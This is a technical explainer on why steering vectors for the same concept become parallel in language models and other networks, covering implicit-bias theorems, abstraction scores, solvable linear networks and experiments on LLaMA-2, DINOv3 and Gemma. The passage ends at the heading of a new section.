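Suppose woman − man points in the same direction as queen − king and is $k$ times as long. By the log-odds formula, the log-odds of "woman" over "man" are $k$ times those of "queen" over "king" in every context. The converse also holds if the context embeddings span the whole space. So a change of coordinates by $A$ keeps parallel vectors parallel, even though it can set the angle between the vectors of two *different* concepts to almost anything. Parallel gender vectors are a regularity in the model's predictions, and the explanation has to come from the data or the training.

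Jiang and colleagues give two explanations. If every pair has the same odds in the data, a model that has learned those odds must have parallel steering vectors, at least in part of the space. Gradient descent can still produce parallel vectors when the odds differ, because it solves the same classification problem for every pair.

### A language made of binary concepts

Their *latent conditional model* is a simplified language with $m$ concepts, each equal to 0 or 1. Each token represents one combination of values, and every combination has its own token. If royalty and gender were the only concepts, the vocabulary would be man (0, 0), woman (0, 1), king (1, 0) and queen (1, 1).

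A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open, which we write as (1, ?), while "She is a" is (?, 1). The probability of a token is the probability of its concept values given the values that the context fixes. After (1, ?), the probability of "queen" is the probability that a royal person is female, and "man" and "woman" have probability zero. Concepts may depend on each other, and a graph links those that do so directly. Given the values of its neighbours in the graph, a concept is independent of all the other concepts.

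Jiang and colleagues replace the transformer with two lookup tables. One holds an embedding $\lambda(d)$ for each of the $3^m$ possible contexts $d$, and the other holds an unembedding $\gamma(c)$ for each of the $2^m$ tokens. A softmax turns the inner products of embeddings and unembeddings into probabilities, as in a language model. The model has no layers, so the results don't depend on the transformer's architecture.

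### Matched odds

Suppose 40% of the people in the training text are women, whatever their rank. In a context that leaves gender open, a well-trained model gives "queen" over "king" log-odds of $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$, and it gives "woman" over "man" the same. Write $\Delta_{\text{royal}}$ for queen − king and $\Delta_{\text{common}}$ for woman − man. Then

$$\lambda(d)\cdot\Delta_{\text{royal}} = \lambda(d)\cdot\Delta_{\text{common}} = -0.41,$$

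and subtracting gives $\lambda(d)\cdot(\Delta_{\text{royal}}-\Delta_{\text{common}}) = 0$. The two steering vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to every context that leaves gender open. If we project both onto the span of those contexts' embeddings, they become identical.

Theorem 3 generalizes this argument. If the model's log-odds for every pair equal the concept's overall log-odds in every context that does not determine the concept's value, then the concept's steering vectors are parallel after the projection.

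The projection is necessary because some contexts fix the concept. After "She is a", the true probability of "king" is zero, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are infinite. A trained model only reaches some large finite value, perhaps 8 for one pair and 12 for another, so matched odds don't constrain the steering vectors in the directions that these contexts use. The projection therefore leaves out a lot of each steering vector. If exactly half of the people were women, the log-odds in contexts that leave the concept open would be 0, both projected vectors would vanish, and Theorem 3 wouldn't cover any part of either steering vector.

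The assumption is also demanding. It holds when all the concepts are independent and the model also matches the odds of "woman" over "man" in contexts such as (1, ?), where neither word ever occurs and the model can't learn their ratio from the data. In real text, the odds of female over male differ between sentences about nurses and plumbers. For correlated concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the projected steering vectors of a concept with $n$ neighbours in the graph lie in a subspace of at most $2^n$ dimensions. An independent concept has no neighbours, so the bound is one dimension and its vectors are parallel. With 12 neighbours the bound is 4,096 dimensions, which is no restriction in LLaMA-2.

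### The hidden classification problem

The infinite log-odds that Theorem 3 avoids are the basis of the other explanation. Let $\lambda_F$ be the embedding of a context that fixes gender as female and nothing else, and $\lambda_M$ the embedding of its male counterpart. For a pair with steering vector $\Delta$, the model's odds of the wrong word are $e^{-\lambda_F\cdot\Delta}$ in the first context and $e^{\lambda_M\cdot\Delta}$ in the second. Both should be zero, so Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training problem and minimise

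$$L(\Delta) = e^{-\lambda_F\cdot\Delta} + e^{\lambda_M\cdot\Delta}.$$

This is the loss of a linear classifier with weights $\Delta$ that has to put $\lambda_F$ on its positive side and $\lambda_M$ on its negative side. Once $\Delta$ classifies both correctly, making it longer always reduces the loss, so no finite $\Delta$ brings the loss to zero and $\Delta$ grows without limit. Many directions classify both correctly, so the remaining question is which one gradient descent finds.

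Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for linear classifiers in general. Give each example $x_n$ a sign so that a correct answer means $w\cdot x_n > 0$. If some $w$ gets all the examples right, gradient descent converges to the direction of

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

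This is the *maximum-margin* solution, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. The wide gap results from the exponential in the loss, not from an explicit margin term, because the exponential makes the gradient depend overwhelmingly on the examples closest to the boundary. If one example has $w\cdot x_n = 10$ and another has 12, the first gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much weight in the update, and the ratio increases as $w$ grows. Late updates therefore come almost entirely from the nearest examples. The starting point stays the same size while the sum of the updates grows, so its influence on the direction of $w$ disappears.

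This kind of preference, which comes from the optimiser rather than an explicit term in the loss, is called an *implicit bias*. It depends on how quickly the loss approaches zero as the margin grows. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) found that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses with steep tails, including the logistic loss, but not for losses with heavier tails.

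Every gender pair has the same two examples, $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$, and therefore the same maximum-margin direction. This is Theorem 4. With the embeddings fixed and the unembeddings trained by gradient descent on the sum of these losses,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\cos(\Delta_{\text{royal}},\Delta_{\text{common}}) = 1,$$

and likewise for any two pairs of the concept. The theorem asks only that $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$ be different, but Soudry and colleagues' result needs a little more. If $\lambda_F$ were $2\lambda_M$, no $\Delta$ could put them on opposite sides. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space would practically never coincide in direction like this.

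For a small example, fix $\lambda_F = (1,0,0)$ and $\lambda_M = (0,1,0)$, and start the two steering vectors at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), exact opposites. Each gradient step adds a multiple of (1, −1, 0) to both and leaves the third entry alone. They become $(a,-a,1)$ and $(a,-a,-1)$, with the cosine

$$\frac{2a^2-1}{2a^2+1}.$$

The log-odds of the right word are $a$ in both contexts. When the right word is ten times as likely as the wrong one, the cosine has risen from −1 to 0.83. It reaches 0.95 at odds of 100 to 1 and 0.98 at 1,000 to 1.

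### Training both tables

A language model trains its embeddings as well. To see what this changes, take two vectors $u$ and $v$ and the loss $L = e^{-u\cdot v}$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta L v$ to $u$ and $\eta L u$ to $v$. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

$$u+v \;\to\; (1+\eta L)(u+v), \qquad u-v \;\to\; (1-\eta L)(u-v).$$

The sum keeps its direction and grows, while the difference shrinks, so $u$ and $v$ turn towards each other. If they start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the steps are small, their cosine is 0.92 when the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.1, and 0.98 when it has fallen to 0.01.

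Theorem 5 extends this to a whole concept. It assumes that the steering vectors and the two embeddings $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$ start out orthogonal to each other and equal in length. Every pair then has the same loss at every step, so every steering vector receives the same update, a multiple of $\lambda_F-\lambda_M$. After $t$ steps, each steering vector is its starting vector plus a common vector that grows without limit, so the cosine between any two tends to 1. Training also turns the sum of the steering vectors and the difference $\lambda_F-\lambda_M$ towards each other, as it did with $u$ and $v$. The theorem therefore predicts that a concept's unembedding vectors become parallel to one another and to the difference between the context embeddings. The same direction can then represent gender in words and steer it in contexts.

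Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy the starting condition, so it is less artificial than it looks. Both theorems cover one concept at a time, so they don't determine the angle between the steering vectors for gender and royalty. Jiang and colleagues address that angle in a separate theorem with its own conditions.

### Simulations

Jiang and colleagues trained the two lookup tables on languages with three to seven concepts, using as many dimensions as concepts. For each run, they drew a random graph of dependencies and random conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. They sampled combinations of concept values, hid some values at random and trained the lookup tables to predict the full combination. The results table gives average cosines between steering vectors of the same concept.

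| Setting | Unembeddings | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| 4 concepts | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| 5 concepts | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| 6 concepts | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| 7 concepts, trained with Adam | 0.966 | 0.918 |
| 10 concepts, at most 100 patterns of hidden values | 0.957 | 0.915 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 |
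| 12 concepts, some combinations and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 |

The cosines between the two kinds of steering vector were just as high in the basic runs (0.973 to 0.990), which agrees with Theorem 5. The matched-odds condition generally fails in these languages because the random graphs make concepts depend on each other. The vectors became nearly parallel anyway, which favours the gradient-descent explanation.

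The maximum-margin theorem doesn't cover the result with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, because Adam changes the implicit bias, as Soudry and colleagues warn. But the vectors are still parallel if every pair ends at the same solution, even if that isn't the maximum-margin solution.

The last two rows are probably the closest to real language, where many combinations of concepts have no word. The unembeddings lost little of their alignment, but the embeddings lost much of theirs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger tables needed more training, or that the missing combinations introduced new zero probabilities which pulled the embeddings in other directions. They did not separate the two explanations.

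### Partial alignment in LLaMA-2

Apart from the partly aligned unembedding vectors mentioned earlier, the evidence from LLaMA-2 concerns the prediction that embeddings and unembeddings match. Jiang and colleagues took 150 samples from books for each of four language pairs, discarded very short and very long texts, and averaged the differences between the embeddings of each passage and its translation. The French–Spanish vector was closer to the French⇒Spanish word vector than to those of unrelated concepts. It was almost as close to the vectors for related language contrasts, which is unsurprising since several of them include French.

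A harder test used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ in a word or two that changes the meaning, as in "The delivery truck zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" and the same sentence with "slow". The difference between the two sentence embeddings should be parallel to the difference between the unembeddings of the two words. The average cosine was 0.042, against 0.011 for mismatched sentences and words. The matched average is nearly four times as high, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Jiang and colleagues also compared the sentence pairs with 27 word-pair concepts. The best match, with a cosine of 0.311, was between male⇒female and two versions of a text in which Anne gives birth to a daughter. One version continues "She is a very charming woman", where "she" is Anne. The other has "baby" instead of "woman", so "she" is the daughter.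 Both are female, so the two versions don't differ in gender.

These are early results on a 2023 model. They have the sign the theory predicts but are far smaller than predicted. They were measured only after training, so they can't show whether matched odds, gradient descent or something else produced the alignment.

### Do all pairs share the same contexts?

The loss in Theorems 4 and 5 covers only a fragment of next-token prediction. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed the full loss, with the embeddings fixed and all the unembeddings trained. Suppose that "She is excellent at her role as a" is followed by "doctor" three times in the training data, by "lawyer" once and by "run" never. The log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" should settle at ln 3, while those of "doctor" over "run" should grow without limit. If the model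 has enough dimensions to fit all its contexts, gradient descent makes the weights converge to finite values that match the log-odds in one part of the weight space, and diverge in a maximum-margin direction in an orthogonal part. So the two mechanisms that Jiang and colleagues treat separately operate in the same training run.

That strengthens the theory but doesn't make counterfactual pairs parallel. In Theorem 4 they become parallel because all pairs share the same two contexts, but in real text they share only some. "She is a" can come before "woman" or "queen", but "Long live the" rarely comes before "woman". Suppose the royal pair appeared only in contexts with the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the common pair only in contexts with the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The maximum-margin directions would then be (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, and further training of the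 unembeddings would never bring them closer. Training the embeddings as well doesn't help either. If the pairs share no contexts and all the vectors start at right angles, each pair's vectors move only within the span of the starting vectors of that pair and its contexts, so the cosine between $\Delta_{\text{royal}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{common}}$ stays at 0.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied transformers in a similar situation. In their simplest language, each of 800 contexts describes a coloured shape and has one correct next token, from a set of eight such as "red circle". Contexts that describe a red circle therefore never share a next token with contexts that describe a red square. Even so, early in training, the similarity between the embeddings of two contexts depended on how many attributes they shared. If the inner products are exactly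 2, 1 and 0 for two, one and no shared attributes, the vector from blue to red is the same for circles and squares, so the cosine between the two vectors is 1.

With more training, the networks, especially the larger ones, moved towards an arrangement in which all eight groups are equally far apart and the two blue-to-red vectors have a cosine of 0. Unlimited training can therefore create or destroy alignment within a concept, depending on the contexts. Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and decline in alignment in two more complex languages, although some of the early structure remained in one of them.

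This is consistent with Theorem 5, whose contexts leave concepts open and so have several possible continuations. Researchers disagree about which case resembles real training. Thrampoulidis had earlier called a single continuation per context "essentially improbable" in language modelling. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is the norm, because almost every long context occurs only once. They concede that the first few words of a text do recur with different continuations, and that they trained their networks on the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models mostly see fresh text. So neither limit describes a language model very well, and even where the maximum-margin limit applies, the direction approaches it only at a rate of about $1/\log t$.

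### One token per combination, and only the last layer

The assumption that every combination of concepts has exactly one token rules out synonyms, ambiguous words and gaps in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in real models. Park and colleagues' later work on hierarchies relaxes the need for counterfactual pairs, as Lee and colleagues note, but it concerns the geometry of the vectors more than how training produces them. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) start from the data instead of a list of concepts. They centre a matrix that records which tokens follow which contexts, and argue that training leads the embeddings and unembeddings to factor it. Concepts then correspond to the matrix's main factors, without the assumption that each combination has its own token.

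The theory is harder to extend below the last layer. Nacson and colleagues did prove the maximum-margin result for linear networks of any depth, and *Position* (2026) cites a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. But a transformer's residual connections break this property. These results also describe the function that the whole network computes, so they don't imply that the steering vectors at a middle layer are parallel.

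Yet experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite work on a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The non-linear representations they collected came most often from the last layer, the only layer for which there are theorems. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

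## How does this alignment develop over training, and is it ever complete?

In Jiang and colleagues' theorem, the steering vectors of one concept become parallel only in the limit of infinite training. Real networks train for a finite time, and their vectors often stay far from parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, tracked the cosine between two such vectors while a convolutional image network trained. The cosine rose, then fell and levelled off well below 1. They then solved a simpler network exactly, which gives the cosine at every moment of training. In this network, the alignment becomes complete only if the inputs or the training targets meet a special condition. It can also become nearly complete, stay there for most of a long training run, and then decline.

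### A measure from neuroscience

Yang and colleagues call this cosine the *abstraction score*, written $\alpha$. Neuroscientists already called the same quantity the *parallelism score*. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes the kind of task it comes from. An animal learns two sets of stimulus–response pairings and has to switch between them without a cue. The switch is easy if the brain represents the pairings so that a single dividing surface, shifted or rotated a little, works for both sets. Representations like this have been found in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, and in artificial networks trained on such tasks.

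*Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) credits the score to a 2020 paper by Bernardi and colleagues and defines it for any number of two-valued variables. To score one variable out of $k$, each of the $2^{k-1}$ settings of the other variables gives one vector, the mean activity for one value of the scored variable minus the mean activity for the other. The score is the average of the cosines between these vectors. With two variables there are only two vectors and one cosine, which is $\alpha$. In the terms of the earlier sections, the score is a within-concept cosine computed from class averages instead of single pairs.

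A code for shape is "abstract" in this sense if it doesn't depend on other features, such as colour. The sign of $\alpha$ matters because at $\alpha=-1$ the vector that turns a red circle into a red square would turn a blue square into a blue circle.

### Four class means, four components

Take images that show a square or a circle, coloured red or blue. Let $s$ be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Average the network's activations over all the images in each class to get four means $\mu_{s,c}$. Any four vectors can be written as

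$$\mu_{s,c} = \mu_0 + s\,\mu_S + c\,\mu_C + sc\,\mu_{SC}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the overall mean, $\mu_S$ the shape component and $\mu_C$ the colour component. The last term is the *interaction component*, which depends on the combination of shape and colour and on neither alone. It has a positive sign for red squares and blue circles and a negative sign for the other two classes. Each component is the average of the class means after each is multiplied by the matching sign, for example $\mu_S = \tfrac14\sum_{s,c} s\,\mu_{s,c}$.

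The shape vector among red images is the red-square mean minus the red-circle mean. The overall mean and the colour component cancel, and the same happens among blue images, which leaves

$$u_{\text{red}} = 2(\mu_S + \mu_{SC}), \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = 2(\mu_S - \mu_{SC}).$$

So the interaction component is the only thing that can make the two differ. If it is orthogonal to the shape component, both vectors have the same length, and the cosine between them is

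$$\alpha = \frac{\|\mu_S\|^2 - \|\mu_{SC}\|^2}{\|\mu_S\|^2 + \|\mu_{SC}\|^2} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|\mu_{SC}\|^2}{\|\mu_S\|^2}.$$

With no interaction, $\nu=0$ and $\alpha=1$. When the interaction and the shape component have equal length, $\alpha=0$, and when the interaction is longer, $\alpha$ is negative.

We can use the toy words from the first section to see how much the orthogonality matters. For man, woman, king and queen, the gender component is (0, 1, 0.25) and the interaction of gender with royalty is (0, 0, 0.25), which are not quite orthogonal. The formula gives $\nu = 0.059$ and $\alpha = 0.889$, while the true cosine is 0.894.

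Colour has its own score, which compares the same interaction component with the colour component. If the shape component has length 2 and the colour and interaction components each have length 1, $\alpha$ is 0.6 for shape and 0 for colour. So one concept in a representation can be fairly well aligned while another isn't aligned at all.

### A network that can be solved

The solvable network is linear and has one hidden layer. One weight matrix maps the input to the hidden activations, and a second, the *readout*, maps these to outputs. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of strength $1/\gamma$ on large readout weights. Yang and colleagues add two assumptions.

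They assume that the readout is optimal for the current hidden layer at every moment, as it would be if it learned much faster than the layer below. They also assume that each class has the same number of examples, and that the inner product between two examples depends only on whether they match in shape and whether they match in colour. This symmetry must hold for the inputs, the targets and the initial hidden layer. A wide, randomly initialised layer has approximately the same symmetry as its inputs.

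The symmetry makes all the components orthogonal and lets each grow without affecting the others. It also fixes the cosine between the average shape vector and the average colour vector at 0 from the start. The theory therefore covers only alignment within a concept and can't explain why vectors of different concepts might converge.

Let $x_m$, $y_m$ and $\lambda_m$ be the squared sizes of component $m$ in the inputs, the targets and the hidden layer, and let $a_m = \gamma\lambda_m$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

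$$\dot a_m = 2\gamma\, x_m y_m\,\frac{a_m}{(1+a_m)^2}.$$

A component grows faster if it is large in the inputs and the targets. It also grows in proportion to its own size, because its gradient passes through the hidden layer's existing weights. The denominator slows this growth as the component gets larger. The best readout leaves a fraction $1/(1+a_m)$ of the component unexplained, so a large component has little error left to correct. The readout can also use a large component with small weights, which weakens the gradient further.

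Combining the equations for shape and interaction gives the course of the abstraction score:

$$\dot\alpha = (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{\gamma x_S y_S}{(1+a_S)^2}\left[1 - \nu_x\nu_y\left(\frac{1+a_S}{1+a_{SC}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the interaction-to-shape ratios of the inputs and the targets. Everything outside the square bracket is positive or zero, so the bracket decides whether alignment improves or deteriorates.

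### Where it ends

Late in training the $a_m$ are large and the growth equation becomes $\dot a_m \approx 2\gamma x_m y_m/a_m$. Its solution is $a_m \approx 2\sqrt{\gamma x_m y_m t}$. The ratio of interaction to shape in the hidden layer therefore tends to $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, and

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

The limit does not depend on the initial weights. Alignment is complete in the limit only if the inputs or the targets have no interaction component. Suppose the interaction component is as large as the shape component in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$) and has 4% of its squared size in the targets ($\nu_y = 0.04$). The square root is then 0.2, so $\alpha_\infty = 0.8/1.2 \approx 0.67$.

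The experimenter chooses the targets, and two ordinary ways of labelling the same images have very different effects. One is to label each image with both its shape and its colour, so the target is $(s, c)$. This target has no $sc$ term, so $\nu_y = 0$ and $\alpha_\infty = 1$, however entangled shape and colour are in the pixels. The hidden layer starts with some interaction component, but growing it never lowers the loss, and the shape component outgrows it. Yang and colleagues connect this case with a proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that networks trained to the global optimum of the loss have perfect abstraction in their last layer.

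The other way is to give each of the four classes its own "one-hot" label, (1, 0, 0, 0) for red squares, (0, 1, 0, 0) for blue squares and so on. The shape component of these labels is $\tfrac14(1,1,-1,-1)$ and the interaction component is $\tfrac14(1,-1,-1,1)$. These have the same length, so $\nu_y = 1$ and the labels don't favour shape over the interaction. The final score then depends on the images, and is 0 at $\nu_x = 1$ and 0.67 at $\nu_x = 0.04$. Both labellings contain the same information about each image, and a network that gets one right could get the other right too.

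This helps explain why the two blue-to-red vectors in the previous section's transformers were nearly parallel early in training and became orthogonal later. Each context had one correct next token out of eight, so the labels were one-hot. The formula doesn't strictly apply to those networks, which used a softmax and many more layers, but it does predict the direction of the change. Yang and colleagues expect $\nu_y$ to be non-negligible for next-token prediction in general, because each target is a sample from a distribution instead of a clean label.

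A different kind of theory supports training on many separate labels. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a system that receives noisy observations of a point in a $D$-dimensional space and has to decide simultaneously which side of each of many random boundaries the point is on. An optimal system reports a probability for each boundary, and a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.9 means that the point is probably near it. The distances to $D$ boundaries that face in independent directions are enough to locate the point. So if there are at least $D$ tasks, the system's internal state must contain an estimate of all $D$ coordinates, and with a sigmoid-like output a linear probe can read them off approximately. The noise is necessary because without it the probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and carry no information about distance.

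However, this does not guarantee a high $\alpha$, because a concept can have one probe direction that works everywhere while its steering vectors point in roughly opposite directions. Suppose that the hidden activation is $(s, c, 3sc)$. A probe that uses only the first entry classifies the shape perfectly in both colours, but the shape vectors are (2, 0, 6) for red and (2, 0, −6) for blue, and their cosine is −0.8.

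### Why it can overshoot

At the start of training, both components are small and the denominators are close to 1, so each component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $x_m y_m$. If $\nu_x\nu_y$ is less than 1, the shape component grows faster than the interaction component, and $\alpha$ rises towards 1. Once the shape component is large, the network has mostly learned it, and its growth slows to the square root of time. The interaction component is still small, so it continues to grow exponentially and partly catches up. In the equation for $\dot\alpha$, the factor $(1+a_S)^2$ is now large enough to make the bracket negative.

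Yang and colleagues prove that whenever $0 < \nu_x\nu_y < 1$ and training starts below $\alpha_\infty$, the score crosses its final value, reaches a single peak and returns to the final value from above. Smaller initial weights produce a higher peak because the shape component can get further ahead before it saturates. The peak goes to 1 as the initial size goes to zero, and the overshoot disappears as the initial size goes to infinity.

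The growth equation has an exact solution,

$$F(a_m(t)) = F(a_m(0)) + 2\gamma x_m y_m t, \qquad F(a) = \tfrac12 a^2 + 2a + \ln a,$$

so we can work the example through. Keep $\nu_x\nu_y = 0.04$, start shape and interaction at the same size, so that $\alpha$ begins at 0, and use as the unit of time the time in which a small shape component grows by a factor of $e$.

| Starting size $a_S = a_{SC}$ | Highest $\alpha$ | Time at which $\alpha$ passes 0.9 | Time at which it falls below 0.9 |
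|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | never | – |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 13 | 57 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.5 | 159 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 3.1 | 311 |

All four runs end at a score of 0.67. In the third row, the score reaches 0.9 after 3.5 units of time, stays above 0.9 for another 155, and is still 0.74 at time 1,000. Someone who stopped at time 100 would see a curve that rose early and then barely changed, and would reasonably but wrongly conclude that training makes the vectors permanently parallel.

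Yang and colleagues call this state *metastable*. For any threshold between $\alpha_\infty$ and 1, the time $\alpha$ takes to reach the threshold stays bounded as the initial weights shrink, but the time it spends above the threshold grows without limit, like the logarithm of one over the initial weight size. Whether alignment is complete therefore depends on the order of two limits. If the initial weights shrink to zero first and the training time then grows without limit, $\alpha$ tends to 1. If the training time grows without limit first, $\alpha$ tends to $\alpha_\infty$, however small the initial weights are. Real runs reach neither limit, because they have finite length and nonzero initial weights.

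A weak point in this part of the theory is that the overshoot happens fairly early in training, when the assumption of an optimal readout is least accurate. Yang and colleagues checked the assumption in a network with four hidden units by training the readout at the same rate as the layer below, averaging over 12 random seeds. The two versions had similar losses and abstraction scores late in training but differed at the beginning, where the version with the optimal readout had a peak. A readout that starts at zero has to learn something before it can pass a useful gradient down. They conclude that the assumption is a good approximation later in training but not a faithful model of the earliest phase.

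### Depth

With $L$ hidden layers, Yang and colleagues make one more assumption, that all the layers amplify a given component equally. The late growth equation then becomes $\dot\lambda_m \propto y_m x_m^{1/L}\lambda_m^{-1/L}$, and solving it gives the final interaction-to-shape ratio in the last hidden layer:

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

The inputs and targets have equal weight with one hidden layer, as before, but with six hidden layers the targets have six times the weight of the inputs. More depth therefore improves alignment if the targets have relatively less interaction than the inputs, and worsens it if they have more.

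| Inputs and targets | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_x = 1$, $\nu_y = 0.04$ | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| $\nu_x = 0.04$, $\nu_y = 1$ (one-hot labels) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Even with unlimited depth the first row would only reach 0.92, which is the targets' own abstraction score.

Within one network, each layer multiplies the ratio by the same factor, so the layers are evenly spaced between inputs and targets on the scale of $\ln\nu$. In the six-layer network of the first row, $\alpha$ is 0.23 in the first hidden layer, 0.60 in the third and 0.88 in the sixth. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the reports in the previous section that concepts are most linear in the middle layers of language models. The formula could explain a decline towards the output if next-token targets have a lot of interaction, but it doesn't predict a peak in the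 middle, because its score always rises or falls steadily from layer to layer.

### Erf, ReLU and the attenuation law

In real networks, each hidden unit computes a value, the *preactivation*, and applies a nonlinear function to it to get the activation. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and two kinds of nonlinear function, erf and ReLU. Erf is an S-shaped curve much like tanh. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and its "leaky" variant multiplies them by a small slope instead.

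Both functions weaken alignment or leave it unchanged. In an infinitely wide layer with the same symmetry, the score of the activations equals the score of the preactivations times a factor between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues call this the *attenuation law*. They prove it for erf and leaky ReLU, including plain ReLU, and conjecture that it holds for more functions.

For example, suppose a unit's preactivation is $s + c$, which has no interaction component. It is 2 for a red square, 0 for a red circle or a blue square, and −2 for a blue circle. ReLU changes only the −2, to 0. This creates an interaction component, because the unit's output now differs by 2 between red squares and red circles but is the same for blue squares and blue circles.

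In an infinitely wide layer whose preactivations have equal shape and colour components, no overall mean and no interaction, the ReLU formula gives a drop in $\alpha$ from 1 to about 0.47, while erf leaves it at 1. Because erf is an odd function, the activations for blue circles remain exactly the negative of those for red squares, and likewise for the other two classes, so the shape vectors stay equal. If the preactivations have a nonzero overall mean, erf no longer guarantees this.

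The effect of training also depends on the activation function. With erf, the final score of the preactivations is close to that of the linear network when the function's inputs are small and the penalty on the readout is weak. Separate labels for shape and colour always give $\alpha_\infty = 1$ in the linear network, but under ReLU, with equally large shape and colour components, they do so only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. When the interaction in the inputs has three times the squared size of the shape component, the ReLU formula gives a final score of about 0.12, and the score tends to −1 as $\nu_x$ grows further. Leaky ReLU falls between the linear network and ReLU. With a slope of 0.5 for negative values, alignment remains complete up to $\nu_x = 9$.

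Alleman and colleagues had found this dependence on the nonlinearity in experiments two years earlier. They drew four random cluster centres, labelled two of the clusters 0 and the other two 1, and trained networks with one hidden layer to classify noisy samples. In tanh networks, the hidden layer took on the geometry of the labels and had a high parallelism score. In ReLU networks, it retained the geometry of the inputs. Groupings of the clusters that the networks were not trained on became easier to decode during training in ReLU networks and harder to decode in tanh networks.

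They attribute this to the gradients. A ReLU unit receives a gradient only from inputs that activate it, so it becomes increasingly specialised in the clusters it happened to respond to at the start. A tanh unit saturates at both ends, so it learns most from inputs that don't yet produce a strong response in either direction. This evens out its responses within a class.

Alleman and colleagues also varied how separable the two classes were in the input. When each class consisted of opposite corners of a square, so that the label was pure interaction in Yang and colleagues' terms, neither tanh nor ReLU networks got a high parallelism score. A small departure from that arrangement was enough for tanh networks to adopt the geometry of the labels, whereas ReLU networks changed gradually. Adding noise to the training data made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks, with a sharp transition.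 The tendency of networks with S-shaped activation functions to adopt the geometry of the labels therefore depends on how clearly the inputs support those labels.

### Tests on larger networks

To test the linear theory where its assumptions fail, Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets (convolutional image networks with residual connections). They used synthetic pictures of simple objects from the 3dshapes dataset, with two shapes, two colours and 1,000 images per class. The size and orientation of the object and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. Over 20 random seeds, larger initial weights lowered the highest score reached in the last layer. Deeper networks ended with higher scores, and in a network of depth 8 the final score rose from layer to layer. These trends match the direction the theory predicts, but the comparison doesn't test whether its formulas predict the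 actual values.

Recordings from the visual cortex of macaques provide similar evidence. Yang and colleagues compared area V4 with the inferior temporal cortex, which processes images later. They sorted the images by whether the object was natural and whether it had limbs. The later area represented both concepts significantly more abstractly.

They tested the attenuation law on two large pretrained transformers, which use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They measured $\alpha$ in the residual stream at a given layer, replaced GELU with the identity function in the feed-forward block just before that layer, then ran the model again and remeasured $\alpha$. In DINOv3, an image model tested on the 3dshapes task, removing GELU improved or preserved the alignment of the shape vectors in every layer. Alignment also tended to improve with depth in the unmodified model.

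The language test used the final residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's small open models. It covered 18 bilingual concepts, such as English⇒Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Removing GELU raised the abstraction score for all 18. A higher score should also help a probe fitted in one context work in another, and the probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18 concepts. The average gain in accuracy was about one percentage point.

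A result that holds for all eighteen concepts is unlikely to be luck, though the concepts are closely related and so aren't independent trials. Attenuation is a plausible cause, but the law covers the activations of one infinitely wide layer, while the residual stream is a sum of many updates, and the experiment changed only one of them. Replacing GELU also changes the size of that update, because negative values that GELU would have almost erased now pass through, and the change in size alone could shift the score. Using the better-aligned vectors for steering is also complicated, because they describe a model with one of its nonlinearities removed but would have to be added to the activations of a model that still has it.

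## Does training make the steering vectors of unrelated concepts orthogonal?

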